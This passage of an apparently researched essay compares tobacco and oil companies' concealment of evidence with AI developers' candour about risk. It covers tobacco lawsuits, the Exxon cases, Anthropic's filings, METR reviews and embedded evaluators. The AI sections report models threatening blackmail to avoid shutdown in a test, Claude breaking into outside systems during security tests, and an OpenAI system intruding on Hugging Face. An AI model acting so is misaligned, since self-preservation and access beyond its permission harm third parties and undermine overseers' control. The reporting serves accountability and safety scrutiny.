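If doubt caused much of the delay, countries with less doubt should have acted sooner, and some did. Sweden and Norway taxed carbon in 1991, although Norway exports oil, and the European Union began trading emission permits in 2005. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* cites a comparison of newspapers in 2001 and 2007 in which American papers used twice as many words suggesting uncertainty about climate as Spanish papers did.

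But the United States also differs from Europe in ways unrelated to doubt. It has large coal and oil industries, long driving distances and a Senate in which 41 of 100 members can block most bills. Europe had failures too. The European Commission proposed a tax on carbon and energy in 1992, but industry fought it hard and the member governments never adopted it. European companies could evidently oppose a climate law effectively without persuading the public that the science was wrong.

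Counting campaigns across countries can also mislead, because opposition often follows policy. A study of organisations that oppose climate action, reported by Stanford University (2025), found that their common feature was that they reacted to government climate policies. They were less likely to exist in countries where oil revenue made up more of the economy, perhaps because governments there already protected the industry. The study excluded companies and did not examine who funded the organisations, so it cannot show how much industry was responsible for the opposition.

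Comparing countries doesn't clearly show how much delay the tobacco industry caused either, because cigarette makers fought regulation in both Britain and the United States. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, six years before the United States, but its packs carried no health warning until 1971, five years after American ones.

The evidence for delay is firmest where companies worked directly to block or weaken a law. The cigarette makers probably caused most of the seven-year wait for warnings in advertisements, and lobbying probably made the Waxman-Markey climate bill noticeably less likely to pass. It is reasonable to think that doubt helped in both cases, since it gave reluctant politicians an excuse not to act and left voters less worried than they should have been. But no study has isolated the effect of doubt on a law, so any estimate of the years of delay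 or deaths it caused on its own is a guess.

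## How the documents came out and what courts made of them

In 1960 a jury found for the tobacco companies in a suit over whether cigarettes had given a smoker named Lartigue lung cancer. The jurors had not seen Claude Teague's survey for R.J. Reynolds or the report by the British scientists who toured American laboratories in 1958. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) argue in *Decades of Deceit* that such papers would surely have changed the verdict. They were Minnesota's lawyers against the industry and may be too confident, since the studies Teague reviewed were already public. But the companies would have found it much harder to dismiss those studies if jurors had known that a company chemist found them persuasive.

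Cigarette makers kept most of their files out of court for another three decades, largely by making lawsuits too expensive to pursue. They resisted discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can force the other to hand over internal documents. When they had to hand over documents, they obtained confidentiality orders that stopped one smoker's lawyer from sharing them with the next. A lawyer for Reynolds said in 1988 that the company had won its cases by making the other side spend all its money.

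### Leaks and defectors

Merrell Williams was a paralegal at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, that sorted Brown & Williamson's papers to prepare for lawsuits. Beginning in 1988, he smuggled documents out, copied them and put them back, eventually collecting about 4,000 pages. In May 1994, a box of them reached Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. The sender used the name "Mr. Butts", after a cartoon cigarette.

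Brown & Williamson said, correctly, that the papers were stolen. It also accused Williams of wanting money, with some reason, because he had asked the company for compensation for his heart disease and later accepted help from a plaintiffs' lawyer to buy a house. But the company more or less confirmed that the papers were genuine by going to court to recover them. It failed to get them back from Congress or the university, which put them online in July 1995.

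Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's head of research until it fired him in 1993, could explain what such papers meant. In 1995 he testified that the company's chief executive had known nicotine was addictive, despite telling Congress otherwise, and that a company lawyer had cut the minutes of a scientific meeting. CBS held back an interview with him because its lawyers feared a lawsuit for encouraging him to break a confidentiality agreement. It broadcast the interview in February 1996, after *The Wall Street Journal* had published his testimony. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand and gave reporters a 500-page file attacking his character. The *Journal* found that much of the file did not hold up. Wigand's word alone would have been fairly weak evidence, since a dismissed executive may well have a grievance, but the leaked papers supported him on nicotine.

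The last important defector was Liggett, a cigarette company that had only about 2 percent of the American market and could not afford to lose a large case. In March 1997 it settled with 22 states, acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and agreed to hand over papers, including records of meetings with other companies' lawyers.

### The Minnesota trial

*The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) reports that lawsuits in the 1980s had produced about 1.7 million pages of tobacco industry documents. The suit that Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield filed in August 1994 produced about 35 million. The state and the insurer sued to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. This weakened the industry's usual argument that smokers had chosen to take the risk, because the plaintiffs had not made that choice. Their lawyers also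 demanded the companies' indexes of their own files and used them to work out which documents to request.

The hardest fight was over privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential. Minnesota argued that a scientific report does not become legal advice just because someone sends it to a lawyer. It also relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes the protection when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. The trial court found enough initial evidence of fraud to apply the exception, and a court-appointed official reviewed the disputed documents by category. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court and lost, and 39,000 more documents came out during the trial.

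The parties settled on 8 May 1998, just before the case went to the jury, so no jury ruled on either side's account. Ciresi and colleagues estimated the payments at $6.1 billion to the state over 25 years and $469 million to Blue Cross over five. The companies also had to take down their billboards in Minnesota and open a public archive of documents. According to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008), the companies said they settled because they could not get a fair trial, complaining of a biased judge and unusually tough consumer laws.

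### The 1998 national settlement

On 23 November 1998, the four largest cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying for as long as they sold cigarettes. They also gave up outdoor advertising, cartoon characters and branded merchandise, closed the Tobacco Institute, and paid for a foundation to discourage young people from smoking. In return, the states dropped their claims for the cost of treating smokers.

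Smokers paid most of the settlement money through higher cigarette prices. Including about $40 billion from settlements with the other four states, the companies owed roughly $246 billion, or $9.8 billion a year. Americans were then buying about 24 billion packs a year, so the companies needed about 41 cents a pack to cover the payments. Philip Morris and Reynolds raised their prices by 45 cents a pack on the day of the agreement. The higher price discouraged smoking, which probably benefited the public more than the payments did, since most states spent little of the money on tobacco control. But shareholders lost much less than the total, so the settlement is a weaker warning to other industries.

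The agreement also required the companies to post their litigation documents online and keep adding to them until 2010. *Open doorway to truth* estimates that about 70 million pages came out under this agreement and Minnesota's, while other researchers have counted 47 million. Outsiders know much less about Japan Tobacco, because it did not sign the agreement and faced few lawsuits. According to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in China*, it had faced only 24 by May 2008, compared with 3,329 against British American Tobacco by the end of 2007.

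### The racketeering judgment

The federal government brought its own case in September 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law Congress wrote mainly to fight organised crime. The government demanded $280 billion, its estimate of the profits the companies had made by deceiving people. The trial before Judge Gladys Kessler ran from September 2004 to June 2005.

In August 2006 Kessler found that the companies had conspired for about 50 years to deceive the public about disease, addiction, their control of nicotine, "light" cigarettes, second-hand smoke and their marketing to teenagers. She also found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents. She did not hold Liggett liable, because it had left the conspiracy.

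Judge Kessler's findings carry more weight than the government's filings, which were one side's allegations. She made them after months of testimony in which the companies could call witnesses and challenge the documents. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, a scientist whose study the government's filings listed among "examples of scientific fraud" called their description of him defamatory. An appeals court upheld most of Kessler's judgment in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2010.

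The remedies were much weaker than the findings. In February 2005, during the trial, the appeals court had ruled that the civil part of the racketeering law lets judges prevent future violations but not take back past profits. That ended the claim for $280 billion and meant that Kessler could not order the companies to pay for a $10 billion programme to help smokers quit. She could only ban terms such as "light" and "low tar", extend the duty to publish documents until 2021, and order the companies to publish corrective statements. The companies fought over the wording for 11 years, and the first statements appeared in November 2017.

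### Oil company files

The oil documents came out less dramatically. In September 2015 InsideClimate News began publishing articles about Exxon's early climate research, and a Columbia University journalism team published similar findings in the *Los Angeles Times* the following month. The reporters interviewed former employees and used several archives, including papers that ExxonMobil had given to the University of Texas. The donation suggests that the company was not trying to bury its climate research, though the papers had attracted little attention at the university. The articles prompted New York's attorney general to subpoena the company that November.

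Congress began investigating later and obtained less. In October 2021 a House committee questioned the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron and the American businesses of Shell and BP, who all denied spreading disinformation. The committee then subpoenaed the companies, the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce. It complained that many of the documents it received were irrelevant or heavily blacked out, while the companies said they had cooperated. The House inquiry ended when Republicans took control in January 2023, and Democrats in the Senate published more documents in 2024. Most of these dated from 2015 or later, so they contained little about early knowledge of warming.

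### New York's case against ExxonMobil

New York sued ExxonMobil in October 2018, accusing it of misleading investors, not of casting doubt on climate science. The company had told investors that it accounted for future climate policy by applying a "proxy cost" to carbon emissions. According to the state, its planners often used a lower figure or none at all. For a project that emits 1 million tons a year, a proxy cost of $80 a ton would add $80 million to annual costs, while $40 a ton would add $40 million, so the lower figure could make a doubtful project look profitable.

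ExxonMobil replied that the two figures had different purposes. It used the proxy cost to forecast how climate policies around the world would affect demand for oil and gas. The other figure, which was often lower, covered the taxes and fees it expected to pay on a particular project.

Justice Barry Ostrager accepted this explanation in December 2019. He found that the state had not proved that ExxonMobil made any statement that would have misled a reasonable investor about something important. No investor had testified to being misled. ExxonMobil won even though New York had sued under the Martin Act, a state law that is unusually favourable to the state and does not require proof of intent. The state had dropped its other fraud claims at the end of the trial.

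The verdict is good evidence that ExxonMobil did not cheat its shareholders in this way. It has little bearing on the advertorials, because Ostrager did not have to decide whether the company had misled the public about warming. He also wrote that he was not excusing the company from responsibility for its emissions.

### Boulder's suit against Suncor and ExxonMobil

The city and county of Boulder sued fossil fuel companies, accusing them of selling fuels at levels that altered the climate while hiding the danger from the public. They want the companies to pay part of the cost of dealing with heat waves, wildfires, droughts and floods. According to Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, their claims include nuisance, trespass, conspiracy and violation of Colorado's consumer protection law.

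The companies argue that federal law blocks the suit, whatever the facts. Greenhouse gases from every state and country mix in the air, so they argue that a Colorado jury that awarded damages would in effect be penalising emissions worldwide. They say that the Constitution's structure reserves such disputes for federal law, and that the Clean Air Act rules out state claims like these. They also warn that conflicting verdicts could cost the industry billions of dollars. The Trump administration supports them, as do 26 states, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

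Boulder answers that states have always compensated residents for harm that began elsewhere, such as injuries from badly designed cars or from asbestos. The Colorado Supreme Court agreed, five to two, in May 2025. As Nate Raymond of Reuters reported, Justice Richard Gabriel wrote that suing companies is not the same as regulating them, even if they change their behaviour in response. Justice Carlos Samour, dissenting, feared "regulatory chaos".

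Alejandro Camacho of the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in Boulder's favor on Legal Planet. He points out that the Clean Air Act regulates what companies put into the air, not what they tell the public. He also cites *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, in which the Supreme Court allowed punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company even though federal law controlled nuclear safety.

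Eight justices heard the case on 5 October 2026. Samuel Alito, who holds shares in the oil company ConocoPhillips, did not take part. Chief Justice John Roberts said he was "not quite sure" how the suit differed from others the Court had allowed in state courts (Sanders, 2026, *The Supreme Court justices weren't buying some of Big Oil's arguments*). Elena Kagan compared the suit to the tobacco suits of the 1990s. The companies' lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, called the climate cases a "very different book". Sanders writes for an outlet with ties to the Center for Climate Integrity, which supports such suits, and the article's headline makes the hearing sound more one-sided than it was. Brett Kavanaugh suggested that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" on pollution that crosses state lines (Drugmand).

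Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices that the case was about deception, not emissions. That is true of the consumer protection claim but harder to maintain for the damages. Boulder's wildfires and floods are linked to emissions, so Boulder must eventually show that the deception led people to burn more fuel. Even Justice Kagan suggested at one point that Boulder's theory depended on holding the companies responsible for excessive emissions.

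The justices may not decide any of this. They had asked both sides to address whether the Court could hear the case, because it normally reviews state rulings only after a final judgment. Ketanji Brown Jackson asked why the Court should not wait for the Colorado courts to finish. Shanmugam conceded that the companies' only injury so far was the cost of defending themselves.

The Court had not ruled by early December 2026. Beveridge & Diamond's *Climate Change and State Authority* gives July 2027 as the likely deadline. More than two dozen similar suits depend on the outcome, and none has gone to trial. A broad win for the companies would end most of them. A narrower win might stop Colorado from applying its law to emissions elsewhere but let the deception claims continue. If the Court dismisses the case or splits four to four, the Colorado ruling will stand and Boulder can proceed to discovery,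 where it could demand internal documents that the companies have not released.

### How liability affects what companies choose to know

Courts punish a company more severely if it knew of a danger and hid it. This gives a company that already knows a reason to speak up, but it can also give one that doesn't know a reason not to find out. Suppose a product turns out to be harmful, and hiding the harm brings an extra $400 million in punitive damages if the company's papers come out. In this invented example, the average costs are:

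| What the company does | Damages to customers | Average punitive damages | Lost sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tests the product | $100m | $0 | $0 | $100m |
| Tests it and warns customers | $20m | $0 | $150m | $170m |
| Tests it and hides the result, 10% chance of exposure | $100m | $40m | $0 | $140m |
| Tests it and hides the result, 25% chance of exposure | $100m | $100m | $0 | $200m |

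Once the company knows of the harm, warning people is cheaper than hiding it if the chance of exposure is above 17.5 percent. Leaks and legal discovery therefore give the company a financial reason to disclose what it knows. But never testing for the harm is cheaper still, and a higher chance of exposure only gives the company more reason not to test.

Tobacco lawyers understood this problem. In 1970 David Hardy, an outside lawyer for the industry, warned Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer about company scientists' statements. He wrote that evidence of "actual knowledge" that smoking was dangerous could win a case for a smoker and justify punitive damages, and that its psychological effect on a jury would "undoubtedly be devastating". Any competent lawyer might have given that warning, but what the company did with such advice is harder to defend. By the late 1980s, according to PBS, its lawyers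 were deciding who could know about which studies, and asked not to be told about the most sensitive ones. Company lawyer J.K. Wells's 1986 advice to stop producing information useful to plaintiffs went further, because it would have prevented research that could have protected customers.

Fear of lawsuits also put existing research at risk. In a 1969 memo, Murray Senkus, the research director at Reynolds, told the company's lawyers that if its defence required it, "we will promptly remove all such reports from our files". The memo came out at the Minnesota trial, but nothing presented that day suggested that Reynolds had removed any reports, according to the Associated Press' *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers, researchers consulted*. The US government suspected British American Tobacco of using its "document retention policy" to destroy research, and sought a lawyer's 1990 memo about the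 policy. Farsetta's *Foyled Again, by Big Tobacco* reports that a court ordered the company at least three times to release the memo, which the company maintained was privileged.

Companies in other industries have also become careful about what they write down. Critics of American product liability law argue that it discourages car engineers from criticising their own designs frankly, because a plaintiff may read their comments to a jury. In 2024 the judge in the US government's search monopoly case against Google criticised the company for going to such lengths to avoid leaving a paper trail. The incentive was much the same, although that case was about competition rather than a dangerous product.

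There is also evidence that liability encourages disclosure. Liggett admitted the dangers of smoking because it feared ruin in court, and it benefited again when Kessler excused it in 2006. Philip Morris's website statement of October 1999 came less than a month after the federal government sued. The timing suggests that legal pressure mattered, though the company had been under such pressure for years and may have decided that denial was hurting its reputation. Both admissions came decades after the public science was settled, so liability seems to have been more effective at getting companies to admit known facts than to report new ones.

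The law can reduce the advantage of ignorance by making companies pay for failing to investigate. When an appeals court upheld the Lartigue verdict in 1963, it wrote that a manufacturer "is not an insurer against the unknowable". Ten years later the same court ruled in an asbestos case, *Borel v. Fibreboard*, that a manufacturer must test its products and keep up with the science as an expert would. In the example above, if a company that never tested had to pay $200 million instead of $100 million, ignorance would no longer be the cheapest choice. But with a 10 percent chance of exposure, the company would still save money by testing and hiding the result, so a duty to test works only if outsiders have a good chance of seeing the results. Drug regulation in the United States addresses both problems more directly by requiring a company to test a new medicine and give the results to the Food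 and Drug Administration before selling it.

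## What AI developers say about risk and what they keep back

Congress requires drug companies to test new medicines and report the results, but by November 2026 it had not required the same of AI developers for their models. What outsiders know about the most capable models therefore depends heavily on what the developers choose to tell them.

### Public warnings

In May 2023 Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign and thought such fears were exaggerated. Cigarette makers said nothing so alarming about their product in the 1950s. But the 2023 statement was about AI in general and contained no information about any company's own models.

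Amodei's later warnings were more specific. In 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. In September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

In November 2025 Amodei also told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI developers could end up like cigarette or opioid companies, which "knew there were dangers" and did not talk about them. He added that those companies had not prevented the dangers either, so by his own comparison a developer owes the public more than disclosure.

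Developers also publish unflattering test results. As Rogelberg (2026) notes in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, Anthropic reported in May 2025 that some versions of its Opus model had threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude control of an email account at an invented company. Claude found messages showing that it was about to be wiped and that the one employee who could prevent this was having an affair. It threatened to expose him. Anthropic said almost all the popular models it tested from other companies did the same, and that Claude stopped after Anthropic made changes.

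Philip Morris's German laboratory kept its comparable findings private. However, publishing a bad result does a company less harm when its rivals' products do just as badly, and this result came from a test set in a fictional office.

Real incidents are a harder test of openness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and announced them on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts and that these contained a fourth case, from January.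 It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic deserves credit for reporting all this, but the fourth case went unnoticed for seven months, and the company found it because it was preparing to show its records to someone else.

Anthropic was less careful in explaining the incidents to Congress. It wrote that they were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retracted this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei agreed the company could have handled the letter better. Congress most needed to know whether Claude had misaligned goals, meaning goals its developers did not intend. The letter would count as manufactured doubt only if Anthropic had reason to think the reassurance was wrong when it wrote the letter, and the retraction alone does not show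 that it did.

### The securities filing

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the filing required before it could sell shares to the public. In it, the company warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages deal with risks. The risks include models developing too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place and AI systems taking harmful actions "independently and at scale".

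The length of Anthropic's risk-factors section is weak evidence of candour. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors in the company's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose technology isn't expected to threaten civilisation, used 50,400.

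Statements in a filing carry more weight than those in a television interview, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a filing but rarely for what it says on television. If a cigarette maker had told investors in 1961 that its product might kill its customers, the claim that the harm was "not proven" would have been very hard to maintain. But risk factors describe what could happen, usually without the company's view of how likely it is, and they concern the danger to investors. For example, Ortutay quotes Anthropic listing regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation among the consequences of failing to keep safety measures up to date.

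### What is known of private views

The private half of the test is mostly missing for AI, because outsiders have only scattered documents from the developers.

One of those documents is some evidence of honesty. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), published by an Anthropic researcher in November 2025, is adapted from a paper written for colleagues about a month earlier. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) The researcher thought that current models were "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones, which is close to what Anthropic tells the public. However, this is a single document that its author chose to release, and outsiders cannot see what changed between the two versions.

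Departing staff have been at least as alarmed as their employers. The Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned in February 2026 and wrote that the company "constantly" faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that another researcher quit that September and accused frontier developers of "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent.

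These statements are relevant to the opposite accusation, that developers exaggerate the risks. When Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had stopped a largely automated cyberattack, LeCun said it was scaring people with "dubious studies" to get rivals' freely available models regulated out of existence. Supporting this charge with the private-versus-public test would require evidence that Anthropic's staff privately thought the danger was smaller than the company said. The resignations suggest that many of them did not, though people who quit over safety are not a random sample of staff.

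### Staff agreements and unpublished research

Some former OpenAI employees had signed agreements not to criticise the company, so their silence is poor evidence that they had nothing to report. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI required departing staff to sign these lifelong agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and it released most former staff from the agreements.

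That July *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected the right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged this the same month and said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

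There are also several claims that companies held back research:

- **Google:** In 2020 managers told Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru says the company then fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. The paper appeared in 2021.
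- **OpenAI:** *Wired* reported in December 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left, had told colleagues that their team was turning into an advocacy arm. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects.
- **Meta:** Court papers that Reuters reported in November 2025 allege that Meta dropped a 2020 study after it found that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. One employee feared that Meta would look like tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves". Meta said it had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

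The Meta case most resembles tobacco, but it is about social media, and the quotations come from lawyers suing the company. Google's objection to Gebru's paper is hard to assess from outside, since companies sometimes have good reasons to reject a paper. Cunningham's complaint was about jobs rather than catastrophe. None of the three cases involves a developer that privately concluded a model was dangerous and publicly called it safe, which would be the equivalent of the nicotine memos.

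Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has also produced evidence about the company's candour with its board. In testimony made public in 2025, co-founder Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo in 2023 accusing Sam Altman, the chief executive, of a "consistent pattern of lying". OpenAI can point to a law firm's review, which found that product safety concerns were not why the board removed Altman that year. If the memo was accurate, it is a reason to want outside checks on what OpenAI's leaders say, but it is not evidence about any particular model.

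### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best available comparison of public and private evidence comes from METR. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. It gave METR a fuller version than it published.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, not that Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. This reassurance will weaken as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

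The two versions also differed in the way that the private-versus-public test is meant to detect. The fuller version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic says in general terms that it withholds material that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, and a description of gaps in monitoring could well meet both criteria. Even so, the public version gave readers too favourable a picture of the monitoring.

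Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, including that criticism, but did neither. The review was fairly limited, because METR's staff worked only from the internal report and did not inspect the company's systems.

Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. In November, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

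Anthropic disclosed less of the evidence behind a related study of how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason may be sincere, since faster rivals could make AI more dangerous, but a company protecting a commercial lead would say the same, and readers cannot tell which motive decided a particular redaction.

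### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, outside evaluators have begun working inside two frontier developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would do something similar, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

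The published terms differ a good deal. The terms below come mainly from Anthropic's announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What it may see | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space, company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require some redactions |
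| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models used only inside the company |

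OpenAI's arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

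The rule on conversations may prove the most important restriction. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This stops Apollo from publishing office gossip about OpenAI, but an engineer who reports a hidden problem may also have no way to make it public without the company's agreement. Apollo is still allowed to say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and to explain how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

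Transluce also has some useful protections. It takes no payment from OpenAI, it will report which access requests the company turned down, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings.

The Council for Tobacco Research steered scientists away from dangerous questions but generally let them publish. AI evaluators do study such questions, but AI developers control much of what the public can read about the findings.

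Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, because METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses these ties, including that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and its reviews have been critical enough that the ties don't settle the question. The objection about access is much harder to answer. Anthropic can end METR's access if it dislikes a report, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners for that reason. The same objection applies at OpenAI.

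In a shorter exercise in February and March 2026, Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving an outside group, METR, access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This included the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering).

### How this differs from what tobacco companies knew

When Wakeham listed the carcinogens in cigarette smoke in 1961, smokers were already dying of lung cancer. The worst harms that AI developers warn about have not happened, so the developers' knowledge of them is partly a forecast. Exxon's knowledge of global warming was also a forecast, but its scientists could calculate temperatures from the physics of carbon dioxide, and others could later check them against thermometer readings. AI developers have no comparable formula for calculating the harms they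 warn about.

Their forecasts are also very hard to score. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 percent. The first expert then gives a safe decade a 90 percent chance and the second gives it 99 percent, so by Bayes' rule a safe decade would favour the second expert by a factor of only 99 ÷ 90, or 1.1. A few quiet years will not disprove Amodei's 2025 estimate of a one in four chance that AI goes "really, really badly", whether or not he sincerely holds it. Experts who have seen much of the same evidence disagree widely, as LeCun and Amodei do, so a company can honestly report any of several views.

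Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss of control over AI as "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine its developers. Cotra, who works with METR, argues that evaluators should therefore publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. Such independent review would be valuable because the experts disagree, and heavy redactions therefore do more damage here than they would in a field with established tests.

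Developers also have some much more concrete knowledge, such as what a model did in a test, whether it broke into a real computer system, and how often their monitoring missed something. These are observations about a product, like the chemistry that Rodgman's department at Reynolds left unpublished, and a company cannot justify withholding them by pointing to uncertainty about the distant future.

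Any chemist in 1955 could buy a packet of Camels and analyse the smoke, but outside researchers cannot test an AI model that its developer keeps to itself. In July 2026 Anthropic had not released its most capable model. That month an OpenAI system broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling it to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the usual outside tests, which take place shortly before release, could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the argument, since it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

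Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, Transluce staff may examine at least one unreleased model but may not publish the results. The agreement is therefore most restrictive about unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

### The suit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the complaint cites documented cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that their technology could someday destroy humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to her request for comment.

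The plaintiffs rely on California's unfair competition law, arguing that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. A private plaintiff can sue under this law only after losing money or property, which is probably why the nonprofits stress that they had to divert resources from other work. The law lets a judge order a company to stop an unlawful practice but does not provide for damages, so the suit cannot lead to punitive damages like those that tobacco lawyers feared.

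It also makes a different accusation from the tobacco cases. The government accused cigarette makers of hiding a danger, while these plaintiffs accuse AI developers of going ahead despite a danger they openly describe. The leaders' warnings make it awkward for the companies to argue in court that the fears are absurd, but a chief executive's forecast does not prove that a particular model will cause harm. The documented break-ins are much stronger evidence of that.

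The suit could still lead companies to say less, because any lawyer who reads the complaint could warn an AI developer about its public statements, much as David Hardy warned Brown & Williamson about its scientists' statements. Speaking openly also protects an AI developer less than it would protect a cigarette maker, because most people an AI system might harm never agreed to take the risk.

Staying silent also carries legal risks, though. Securities law would still require a company that sells shares to disclose important risks, and a lawsuit could expose private warnings that contradict a reassuring public position. A cautious lawyer might therefore tolerate general statements about extinction, which rivals make too, and worry much more about a detailed account of what one model did in one test. If developers followed such a lawyer's advice, the public would still hear general warnings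 about extinction but would learn less about the particular models that might cause it.

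## What AI developers ask of lawmakers

A company that warns the public about AI can still ask lawmakers not to regulate its products. Its letters to governors, lobbying reports and consultation responses are mostly public, so outsiders can compare them with its warnings without seeing internal documents.

### Positions on individual laws

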